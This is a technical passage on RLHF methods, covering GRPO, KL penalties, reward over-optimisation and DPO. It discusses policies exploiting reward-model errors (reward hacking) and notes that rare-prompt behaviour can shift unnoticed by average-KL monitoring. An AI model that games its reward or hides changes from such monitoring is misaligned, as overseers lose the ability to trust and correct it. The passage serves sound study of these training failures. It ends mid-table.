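The researchers checked two weaknesses in the design. The judges included people whose choices had trained the reward model, but labellers who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. The test prompts came from people using instruction-following models, which could put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3 gave similar results.

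The models that labellers preferred were usually, but not always, more truthful. On tasks where the answer should use only the text supplied, InstructGPT models invented information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Most of the PPO models also improved on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The exception was the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT. Labellers had preferred its answers, but it did slightly worse on this test than a GPT-3 of the same size.

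### Replacing the value network with a group average

The value network is often as large as the policy, and it exists only to provide a baseline. A cheaper baseline comes from sampling several responses to the same prompt and comparing their scores. Ahmadian and colleagues tested a leave-one-out version for language models. It builds on REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient algorithm from 1992, and compares each of $G$ responses with the average of the others:

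$$\hat{A}_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

Leaving a response's own score out keeps the baseline independent of the response it judges. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which subtracts the average of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

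For four responses to one prompt, the two formulas give:

| Score | Leave-one-out advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | +0.80 | +1.34 |
| 0.8 | +0.27 | +0.45 |
| 0.4 | −0.27 | −0.45 |
| 0.0 | −0.80 | −1.34 |

Lambert points out that the methods' advantages differ only by a constant factor, apart from the division by the standard deviation. GRPO keeps PPO's clip and puts the KL penalty directly into the loss instead of the reward.

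When the scores are close together, dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the differences between them. Scores of 0.612, 0.608, 0.604 and 0.600 produce exactly the GRPO advantages in the table, although under the Bradley–Terry model raters would prefer the best of these responses to the worst only 50.3% of the time. GRPO can therefore change the weights as much in response to noise in the reward model's scores as to a real difference in quality.

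*DeepSeekMath*'s version also divides each response's contribution by the response's length in tokens. Each token in a bad 400-token answer therefore gets a quarter of the downward push that a token in an equally bad 100-token answer gets. Lambert notes that this kind of averaging comes from common practice, not from the formal derivation.

Group methods save memory but need more sampling. The *DeepSeekMath* run drew 64 responses to each question. It also made only one update per batch, so each update applied to the same policy that had generated the responses. The ratio was therefore 1, and clipping had no effect. DeepSeek later used GRPO on a much larger model (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024).

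Ahmadian and colleagues found that the simpler methods also gave better results. They measured how often GPT-4, used in place of human judges, preferred each model's output to a reference response. On Reddit summaries, leave-one-out training with four samples won 77.9% of the time and PPO 67.6%. On the HH-RLHF dialogues, with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 64.1% and 32.0%. This second gap is suspiciously large, and a badly tuned PPO run may explain part of it, because PPO's responses in that test averaged only 16.5 tokens, against 60.6 for leave-one-out. The researchers did not check GPT-4's judgments against human ones.

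### Which tokens get the credit?

Leave-one-out training and standard GRPO give every token in a response the same advantage. If the letter to the professor scores 0.7 above its group's average, the update raises the log-probability of the greeting, the rambling excuse and the promised date, even if only the letter's courtesy raised its score.

Averaging over many responses corrects much of this. If the phrase "last week" is as common in poor letters as in good ones, the increases and decreases in its probability roughly cancel. But a feature that tends to accompany whatever the reward model scores highly still becomes more likely.

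Suppose half of a policy's replies are polite and score 1, and the other half are blunt and score 0. The baseline is 0.5. Exclamation marks don't affect the score, but 80% of the polite replies contain one and only 20% of the blunt replies do. A reply with an exclamation mark is then polite 80% of the time, so its average advantage is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = +0.3, while the average for a reply without one is −0.3.

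Eliminating blunt replies would by itself raise the share of replies with an exclamation mark from 50% to 80%. The share could well rise further, because polite replies with an exclamation mark come up four times as often as polite replies without one and so receive four times as many upward pushes. How far the exclamation marks spread, including to other kinds of prompt, depends on how the shared weights connect them to politeness.

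Training can therefore reinforce a feature that the reward model does not reward. Developers who tested this reward model for a bias towards exclamation marks would find none, but the trained policy would still use more of them. This is in addition to the problem of features such as length, which some reward models score directly.

PPO's value network could in principle assign credit more precisely, as the λ = 0 column for the letter suggests. But it has to learn each token's value from a score that arrives only at the end, and *DeepSeekMath* argues that this makes it hard to train the network to be accurate at every token. Ahmadian and colleagues varied λ and found that reward was highest at λ = 1 and fell as the value network's intermediate predictions gained influence. Treating the whole response as a single action also did at least as well as treating each token separately, with win rates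 of 70.7% against 70.4% on summaries and 55.3% against 52.3% on the Llama dialogues. They conclude that modelling partial responses is unnecessary in RLHF. This is reasonable if the aim is to raise the reward, but the reward doesn't reflect habits that the reward model doesn't score, and win rates may not reflect them either.

Scoring parts of a response is another way to assign credit more narrowly. *DeepSeekMath* describes a variant of GRPO in which a reward model scores each step of a mathematical solution. A token's advantage is then the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and the steps after it, so a mistake no longer gets credit for good steps before it. This requires a reward model that can judge unfinished work, which is easier for a line of algebra than for a half-written letter. All the tokens within a step still share the same advantage.

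## What does the KL penalty preserve, and where does it fail?

Training on the reward model's score alone would push the policy towards whichever responses score highest, including those that exploit the reward model's faults. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model. For a prompt $x$, the objective is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

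The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The penalty that PPO subtracts from each response's reward is β times a one-sample estimate of this divergence.

### The best possible policy

A few lines of algebra give the policy that maximises this objective. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, sets out a short version. Both terms are averages over the policy's responses, so they combine into one sum:

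$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log c(x, y)\big], \qquad c(x, y) = e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The values of $c$ for the different responses do not add up to 1. Dividing them by their total, $Z(x)$, turns them into a probability distribution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The objective then becomes $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second reaches its maximum, zero, when the policy equals $\pi^*$. Maximising the penalised reward is therefore the same as matching the policy to $\pi^*$. DPO starts from the formula for $\pi^*$ and solves it for the reward.

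Suppose the reference model writes one of three responses, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and scores 0, 1 and 2. At β = 1, the exponential multiplies the probabilities by 1, 2.72 and 7.39, which gives 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74. Dividing these by their total, 2.15, gives the second row of the table.

| β | Score 0 | Score 1 | Score 2 | Average score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
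| 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 1.59 | 1.06 |
| 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.30 |

The ratio between any two responses shows what the penalty preserves:

$$\log \frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)} + \frac{r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)}{\beta}$$

Two responses with the same score keep the relative odds they had in the reference model, whatever the value of β. If one response scores higher than another, its odds relative to the other increase by a factor that depends only on the score gap divided by β, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving β.

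### The Bayesian reading

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the optimum as an application of Bayes' rule, which updates a prior probability using evidence. The reference model gives the prior, the exponential of the reward is the evidence, and $Z$ makes the resulting probabilities add up to 1. In the example, the reference model is six times as likely to write the first response as the third. At β = 1 the evidence favours the third by 7.39 to 1, so the third becomes about 1.2 times as likely as the first.

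On this reading, the penalty helps define the goal of training. Without it, the best policy produces only the highest-scoring response. Korbak and colleagues point out that this would be true even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and training explored every possible response. They cite earlier work in translation, summarisation, story generation and dialogue in which training on reward alone made text less fluent and more repetitive. They also distinguish failures where the target is wrong because the reward is wrong from failures where training doesn't reach a good target.

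Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the Bayesian reading gives little help in choosing β. One difficulty is that the effect of β depends on the reference model. Dymetman works this out for tasks where the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For the optimal policy to be right 90% of the time, β has to be 0.23 if the reference model is right 10% of the time, and 0.45 if it is right half the time. A training run normally applies one β to all its prompts. At β = 0.45, the optimal policy would be right only about 50% of the time on a prompt that the reference model answers correctly 10% of the time.

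### Small differences in score

Because the reward is in an exponent, a small β turns a slight difference in score into a large difference in probability. If two responses are equally likely under the reference model and one scores 0.1 higher, raters would choose the higher-scoring one 52.5% of the time under the Bradley–Terry model.

| β | Share of the higher-scoring response at the optimum |
|---|---|
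| 1 | 52.5% |
| 0.1 | 73% |
| 0.02 | 99.3% |
| 0.001 | All but about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |

At β = 1, the policy reproduces the raters' split. At 0.02, OpenAI's setting for InstructGPT, it produces the slightly preferred response almost every time. A run that stops early will not get that far, but its updates still move the policy in that direction. The exponential also magnifies the reward model's errors. If the reward model overrates a flattering answer by 0.1, that answer's probability is multiplied by the same factor as that of an answer that is really better by 0.1.

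Holding the policy closer to the reference model also has a drawback, because the reference model may be biased. If raters are evenly divided between two answers and the reference model favours one by nine to one, the optimal policy favours it by the same ratio. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) shows that the penalty passes on such biases. In certain cases the imbalance grows and the probability of one answer approaches 100%, which the paper calls preference collapse.

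### Does the penalty protect variety?

A mode is a cluster of likely responses, such as one way of solving a problem, and mode collapse is the loss of all but one or a few modes. Korbak and colleagues credit the penalty with maintaining the diversity of the original model. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference model gives every response some probability, the optimal policy does too, and therefore cannot collapse onto a single response. However, that probability can be tiny. In the last row of the table above, the weaker response is still possible, but too unlikely for anyone ever to see it.

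*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) argues that collapse is often the correct solution to the objective. If β is small and scores differ, nearly all the probability goes to the best-scoring mode. If all correct answers score the same, as in RLVR, an unusual correct answer stays as rare relative to the usual one as it was in the reference model, and lowering β doesn't change that.

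A response that is rare under the reference model can become more likely than a common one only if it has a higher reward. In one simulation, the common response had a reward of 0.75 and the rare one 1.0, and the reference model produced the common one 6.7 times as often. The formula predicts that the two are equally likely at β = 0.132. The rare response did become the more likely one under the optimised policy as β fell from 0.15 to 0.10.

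The penalty for abandoning responses is also small. Suppose a policy drops responses that make up half of the reference model's probability and keeps the relative odds of the rest unchanged. Its KL divergence from the reference model is log 2, or 0.69, so at β = 0.02 the penalty is 0.014 in units of reward. If the policy keeps only responses that make up 1% of the reference model's probability, the penalty is 0.09, which is less than the score gap of 0.1 in the earlier example.

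This is because the standard penalty averages over the policy's own responses, a form known as reverse KL. Forward KL, which averages over the reference model's responses, would be infinite in both cases. *ARMOR* (2026) measured both during training and found that raising β reduced the reverse divergence much faster than the forward one, which suggests that the policy still gave little probability to many of the reference model's responses. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes the loss of variety to reverse KL, and Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, criticise the field's focus on it.

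GX-Chen and colleagues think the choice between forward and reverse KL matters less than β, the rewards and the reference probabilities. A forward KL penalty has a different optimum, but that optimum can also concentrate on one mode. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) also argues that neither direction prevents collapse. More variety is not always useful. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), reverse KL worked better than forward KL on mathematics, probably because forward KL kept the model's choices more random than the task needed.

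The theory does not account for all the collapse that GX-Chen and colleagues observed. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-3B, to write either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. With the ordinary penalty, all but one of the runs ended up producing only one number, usually 1, which the base model already favoured. Equal rewards should have left the base model's odds between the numbers unchanged at the optimum, so the training process probably added to the collapse.

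Sampling noise is one likely cause of this loss of variety. Suppose a policy writes 1 and 2 equally often, but one of them happens to appear more often in a batch, and the update moves the probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4. Either number is equally likely to gain, so the average change is zero, but the policy becomes less varied in both cases. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, repeated updates on a model's own samples reduce its expected entropy (a measure of randomness) even when the average update is zero. The paper proposes a penalty that applies only to drift among the correct responses.

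Another cause, according to Dymetman, is that a real network may be unable to represent the optimum. In his toy example, a model writes three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and a sequence is correct if the first and last tokens match. The model chooses each token by looking only at the one before it, so it can't learn the rule properly. The easiest way to be correct is to repeat one token. At β = 0.2, 97% of the probability went to the three sequences that do this, and at β = 0.1, 97% went to one of them. Another model of the same type would have stayed much closer to the ideal spread over all nine correct sequences, though with more errors.

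The disagreement is therefore largely about the size of β. In GX-Chen and colleagues' own simulations, a large β preserved more of the good answers but also put more probability on poor ones. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the penalty as needing careful tuning because it opposes a pressure that comes from maximising expected reward.

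GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy adds a bonus to the reward for each good response to offset its rarity in the reference model, so that all good responses are equally likely at the optimum. On creative prompts, the model gave an average of 4.01 distinct kinds of answer before training, 3.88 after leave-one-out training, and 4.14 or 4.62 after training with the bonus, depending on the direction of the KL penalty. However, a measure of diversity based on differences in meaning stayed below its starting value even with the bonus.

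### Over-optimisation

Even a policy that keeps its variety can learn to exploit the reward model. Over-optimisation occurs when the reward model's score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure falls. Collecting enough human judgements to trace this during training would be expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human raters with a model. They used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, then optimised policies against the smaller models and tracked the gold model's score.

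They tested PPO and best-of-*n* sampling, which draws *n* responses and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing any weights. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these curves fitted the gain in gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the optimisation method and on the reward model's size and data. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. If $a$ were 1 and $b$ were 0.4, for instance, the reinforcement learning curve would peak at a KL divergence of about 20 and fall back to zero at about 148. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using samples of up to 1,000 responses, and it later predicted the results for samples of up to 60,000.

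Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty had no measurable benefit beyond that of stopping early. Runs with different penalties followed the same curve of gold score against KL divergence, and a larger penalty only made the policy settle at an earlier point on it. At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the small reward model's score but not the gold score. They therefore turned the penalty off in all their other reinforcement learning runs, though they warned that the result could be sensitive to the training settings.

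The fall in gold score suggests that the reward models' errors are more than simple independent noise, which would slow the gains but never reverse them. Gao and colleagues think the policy moves into regions where the reward model's training data no longer apply. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding extra length well after it stops helping.

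These experiments used GPT-3 models, with a model in place of human judges, so they leave out any mismatch between the judge and what people want. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found similar patterns in DPO and related methods. It fitted the reinforcement learning curve to their results, using GPT-4's judgements to measure quality.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a policy should move, given the number of comparisons behind its reward model. They had a 70-billion-parameter reward model label up to 300,000 pairs and trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on the labels. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the KL divergence that developers allow, the achievable gain grows roughly as

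$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

This formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results. It implies that the allowed KL divergence should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A smaller allowance wastes some of the data, and a larger one risks over-optimisation. The formula also implies sharply diminishing returns from labelling. When the amount of data is the limiting factor, going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the achievable gain by only about 11%. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-*n* sampling and a direct reweighting of responses, so the formula is less certain to hold for policies trained by changing their weights.

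### Rare responses with enormous scores

A small KL divergence may offer no protection if the reward model occasionally makes a huge error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) distinguishes light-tailed errors, whose probability falls at least exponentially with size, from heavy-tailed errors, whose probability falls more slowly.

Suppose errors are heavy-tailed, and the reference model's responses score above any large number $t$ with probability $1/t^2$. One response in a million then scores above 1,000. A policy that writes such responses 1% of the time, and otherwise copies the reference model, raises its average score by at least about 10, with a KL divergence of about 0.08. If it instead writes responses that score above a million, only one response in 100,000 has to be of this kind for the same gain, and the KL divergence falls to about 0.00015.

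The average score can therefore rise without limit while the KL divergence shrinks towards zero. Nearly all responses are the same as the reference model's, so the policy is no more useful. The paper's title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

With light-tailed scores, a small KL divergence allows only a small gain in average score. If the scores' errors are also independent of real quality, and quality has no upper limit, then lowering β can raise quality indefinitely. Kwa and colleagues say this independence seems not to hold in practice, and the falling gold scores in Gao and colleagues' experiments support them.

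Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two public reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores mostly followed a roughly normal distribution, which is light-tailed, although the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that the larger model would score very highly. The best one was so improbable that writing it 1% of the time would take a KL divergence of about 13, and doing so would raise the average score by less than 0.03.

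This failure therefore seems unlikely for reward models like those two, though light-tailed scores are only indirect evidence of light-tailed errors. It also cannot occur when the reward has fixed upper and lower limits, as in RLVR, where the reward is 0 or 1. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF works despite imperfect rewards.

### Estimating the penalty

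Training programs estimate the KL divergence from the responses the policy has just written. Let $u$ be the reference model's probability of a token divided by the policy's. The two most common estimators are

$$K1 = -\log u, \qquad K3 = u - 1 - \log u$$

Suppose the policy opens a reply with "Dear" 80% of the time and "Hey" 20% of the time, while the reference model uses each half the time. K1 is 0.47 for "Dear" and −0.92 for "Hey", while K3 is 0.10 for "Dear" and 0.58 for "Hey". Over the policy's replies, both average 0.19, which is the true KL divergence. Many developers prefer K3 because it is never negative and varies less.

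A KL estimator that is correct on average can still give the wrong gradient, depending on whether the program uses it in the reward or the loss. PPO subtracts the estimate from the reward score as a fixed number. If the program instead adds the estimate to the loss, it differentiates the estimator's formula. This leaves out part of the gradient, because changing the weights also changes how often the policy writes each response.

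The table gives the average gradient of the penalty on the adjustable score for "Dear". The correct value is +0.22. A positive value means the penalty pushes the probability of "Dear" back down towards the reference model's 50%. The last column gives the results of Shah and colleagues, who trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems.

| Estimator and position | Average gradient in the example | Training |
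|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | +0.22 | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | Often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | −0.08 | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in the loss (GRPO) | +0.30 | Stable |

Using the K1 estimator of KL in the loss adds noise but no penalty on average. Using K3 in the reward gives the penalty the wrong sign in this example, so it pushes the policy further from the reference model. Using K3 in the loss does restrain the policy, but it follows the gradient of forward KL at each token.

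Tang and Munos (2025) show in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that using K3 in the loss therefore leads to a different optimum. In the earlier example with three responses, if each response were a single token, the probabilities at β = 1 would be 0.27, 0.25 and 0.48 instead of 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. For responses of many tokens, the gradient does not match that of any standard divergence between whole responses. Tang and Munos find such errors in published descriptions of GRPO and in widely used open-source training code, so a developer who sets β in that code is not controlling the penalty in the formula.

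Shah and colleagues found that using K1 in the reward also gave better models than using K3 in the loss. At β = 0.05, its relative advantage for Qwen2.5-7B was 6% on mathematics and 19% on university physics, chemistry and biology questions. For Llama 3.1 8B, the advantage was 16% on mathematics and 4% on the science questions.

None of the four options gives a correct gradient for whole responses when an older version of the policy generated them, as often happens in large training runs. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, study the extra weighting that each form of the penalty needs in that case.

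### Training without the penalty

Some recent methods for training reasoning models have no KL penalty. Dymetman cites two 2025 papers, which introduced the GRPO variants DAPO and Dr. GRPO, as recommending that it be dropped because it is too conservative for long chains of written reasoning. In this setting, developers want the policy to move far from its starting point, and they usually have no learned reward model to over-optimise. Dropping the penalty also frees the memory used by the reference model.

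Shah and colleagues' results partly support this choice. With both stable estimators, a smaller β gave better mathematics scores. But when they trained on responses from policy versions several updates old, runs without a penalty became unstable, while K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss kept training stable. Dropping the penalty also removes any reason to prefer varied answers. With a reward of 0 or 1, a policy that always writes the same correct answer scores as well as one that keeps the base model's full range of correct answers.

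### Changes that the penalty does not limit

The KL divergence in the objective is averaged over the training prompts and the policy's own responses to them. It does not measure how far the weights have moved, so two sets of weights that produce the same response probabilities on those prompts receive the same penalty, however much the weights differ. In practice, the penalty also has little effect on how many weights change.

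Behaviour on rare prompts can also change with almost no increase in the KL penalty. Suppose one training prompt in 100,000 is of a certain kind, and the policy's answers to such prompts change completely, with a KL divergence of 20. This adds 0.0002 to the average KL divergence. At β = 0.02, the added penalty is 0.000004 of reward, so even a tiny gain on the other prompts outweighs it. A developer who monitored the average KL divergence would not notice the change. Gao and colleagues similarly note that a small but well-targeted change to a policy can alter its behaviour substantially while adding little KL divergence.

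The KL penalty is computed only on training prompts. Training can still change the model's answers to other prompts, because the same weights produce all its answers. The penalty restrains those changes only where they also affect answers to training prompts.

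## How does DPO work without a separate reward model?

Under the KL penalty, each reward function has one optimal policy, which is the reference model reweighted by the exponential of the reward. Inverting this relation gives the reward implied by a policy and its reference model. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues used this to train a policy directly on preference pairs, with its own probabilities as the scores.

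### From the optimal policy to the loss

The derivation starts by taking the logarithm of the formula for the optimal policy:

$$\log \pi^*(y \mid x) = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} - \log Z(x)$$

The next step uses the log-ratio, which compares the probability a policy π gives to a response with the reference model's:

$$h_\pi(x, y) = \log\big(\pi(y \mid x) \,/\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

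Solving for the reward then gives

$$r(x, y) = \beta\, h_{\pi^*}(x, y) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Nobody can compute the last term. $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows more than $10^{510}$ responses of 100 tokens alone. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, and $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same in both, so it cancels:

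$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(\beta\, h_{\pi^*}(x, y^+) - \beta\, h_{\pi^*}(x, y^-)\big)$$

This holds for the optimal policy, which is still unknown. DPO puts the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in its place and adjusts the weights until the formula predicts the raters' choices as well as it can. The loss for one pair is the negative log-probability of the choice the rater made, just as for a reward model:

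$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x, y^+) - \hat r(x, y^-)\big), \qquad \hat r(x, y) = \beta\, h_{\pi_\theta}(x, y)$$

The quantity $\hat r$ is the implicit reward. It is positive for responses that training has made more likely and negative for those it has made less likely.

In the previous section's example, the reference model gave three responses probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, their scores were 0, 1 and 2, and the optimal probabilities at β = 1 were 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. The implicit rewards of that policy are −0.77, 0.23 and 1.23, which are the original scores minus 0.77, the value of the missing term $\log Z$. A shift that depends only on the prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the optimal policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove that every reward function can be shifted in this way to become an implicit reward, provided the reference model gives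 every response some probability. DPO therefore still learns a reward model, a point that Lambert says people often misunderstand, but it doesn't use a separate network for it.

### What one gradient step does

Differentiating the loss gives the direction in which a gradient step moves the weights:

$$-\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \beta\, w\, \big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)\big], \qquad w = \sigma\big(\hat r(x, y^-) - \hat r(x, y^+)\big)$$

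The first gradient in the brackets, which supervised fine-tuning also uses, raises the probability of the preferred response, and the second lowers the probability of the rejected one. The weight $w$ is the same factor as in reward-model training but is computed from the implicit reward, so it is largest for pairs that the policy ranks wrongly.

At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so every implicit reward is zero. Every pair therefore has a predicted preference of 0.5, a loss of log 2 ≈ 0.693 and a weight of 0.5. The table shows how these values change with the log-ratio gap at β = 0.1. The gap is the change in the log-odds of $y^+$ against $y^-$ since training began, in nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

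| Log-ratio gap (nats) | Implicit reward gap | Predicted preference for $y^+$ | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −1.0 | 0.27 | 1.313 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.313 | 0.27 |
| 22 | 2.2 | 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.10 |
| 44 | 4.4 | 0.99 | 0.012 | 0.01 |

An implied preference of 90% needs a gap of about 22 nats, so the odds of the preferred response against the rejected one must have grown by a factor of about 3.5 billion. The change per token is much smaller because the gap is spread over many tokens. If both responses have 50 tokens and the change is even, each token in the preferred response becomes 1.25 times as likely and each token in the rejected response 0.8 times as likely.

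At β = 0.5, a gap of 4.4 nats gives the same 90%. A larger β therefore makes the weight fade sooner, which is how β limits drift in DPO. Unlike PPO, DPO never measures the KL divergence on fresh text. Raheja and Pochhi point out that the KL limit consequently holds only at the optimum, not before training reaches it. Because the loss depends only on the gap, the preferred response can become less likely if the rejected one's probability falls faster.

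The weight matters in practice. Rafailov and colleagues also tried unlikelihood training, which raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, but without DPO's weighting. A log-probability has no lower limit, so this training can keep lowering it for rejected responses indefinitely. The resulting model's summaries of Reddit posts consisted mostly of the word "when".

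DPO applies the same weight to every token in a pair. If two letters to the professor open with identical words, the upward and downward pushes on that opening cancel exactly. DPO pushes on everything from the first difference onwards, including length and layout, regardless of why the rater preferred one letter.

### A training run

1. The developers take an SFT model as the policy and keep a frozen copy as the reference model.
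2. They assemble preference pairs. In the original design the SFT model writes two responses to each prompt and people choose between them, but developers often reuse public datasets.
3. The program runs the reference model over each response and records the log-probability.
4. It takes a batch of pairs (64 in the original experiments), runs the policy over both responses in each pair, adds up the token log-probabilities and computes the loss.
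5. It updates the policy's weights and moves on to the next batch.

The DPO loss takes about five lines of code. The original experiments used a default learning rate of one millionth. According to Lambert, DPO's adoption was delayed partly because people had to discover that it needs surprisingly low learning rates.

| | PPO, as in InstructGPT | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Networks in memory | Four, two of them in training | Two, or one if the program stores the reference log-probabilities beforehand |
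| Data | Preference pairs for the reward model, and prompts for the policy to answer | Preference pairs |
| Work for each update | The policy writes responses token by token, and the other networks process them | The policy and the reference model process finished responses, all tokens at once |
| Drift from the reference model | Measured on each new response | Set through β, not measured |

Estimates of how much memory the reference model takes up differ. Lambert says that storing its log-probabilities in advance cuts peak memory by about 50%. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) found that, on Llama 3 8B, a method without a reference model used only about 10% less memory and 20% less running time than standard DPO. The smaller memory figure is more plausible when all the weights are being trained, because a trained weight commonly takes about 16 bytes, including its gradient and the optimiser's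 records, while a frozen one takes 2.

### The original experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks. In the first, GPT-2 Large was given the first few tokens of a film review and had to continue it positively. A sentiment classifier replaced human raters. The researchers sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and paired them in all six ways, making 150,000 pairs. Since the classifier's score was the true reward, they could compare how much reward each method gained at a given KL divergence. Over 22 runs with various methods and settings, DPO gained the most at every KL divergence. It also beat a version of PPO trained on the classifier's own scores, so errors in a learned reward model cannot explain that difference.

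The second task was to summarise Reddit posts, using the human comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. DPO and PPO started from the same SFT version of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and GPT-4 judged their summaries against human-written ones. At temperature 0, where the model always picks its most likely token, DPO won about 61% of the time and PPO 57%. PPO's results got much worse at higher temperatures, while DPO's held up better. On news articles, which neither method had trained on, DPO won 36% of comparisons with the reference summaries and PPO 26%.

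The researchers also had people compare the two methods' Reddit summaries. People preferred DPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred them 54% of the time when its instructions asked for a concise summary, as in the main results, but only 47% when they didn't mention conciseness. DPO's lead was small enough that changing GPT-4's instructions reversed it.

The third task was to answer single requests from HH-RLHF, with the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. DPO was the only computationally efficient method that improved on the preferred responses in the dataset, and it did about as well as generating 128 responses and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest. The researchers also tried a public PPO model but found no prompt or temperature at which it beat the base Pythia model, so they used the best-of-128 method as a rough stand-in for PPO. The early evidence that DPO could match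 PPO therefore came from the film review and summary tasks.

### A squared loss: IPO

Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO) because DPO can overfit when raters nearly always agree. Their objective drops the Bradley–Terry model. As *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) sets out, it maximises the probability that people prefer the policy's response to one from a comparison distribution, minus a KL penalty. The loss for one pair is

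$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

At β = 0.1 the target gap is 5 nats, and the loss pushes any larger gap back down. The table gives the gap that minimises each method's average loss when many raters judge the same pair.

| Share of raters who choose $y^+$ | DPO's best gap (nats) | IPO's best gap (nats) |
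|---|---|---|
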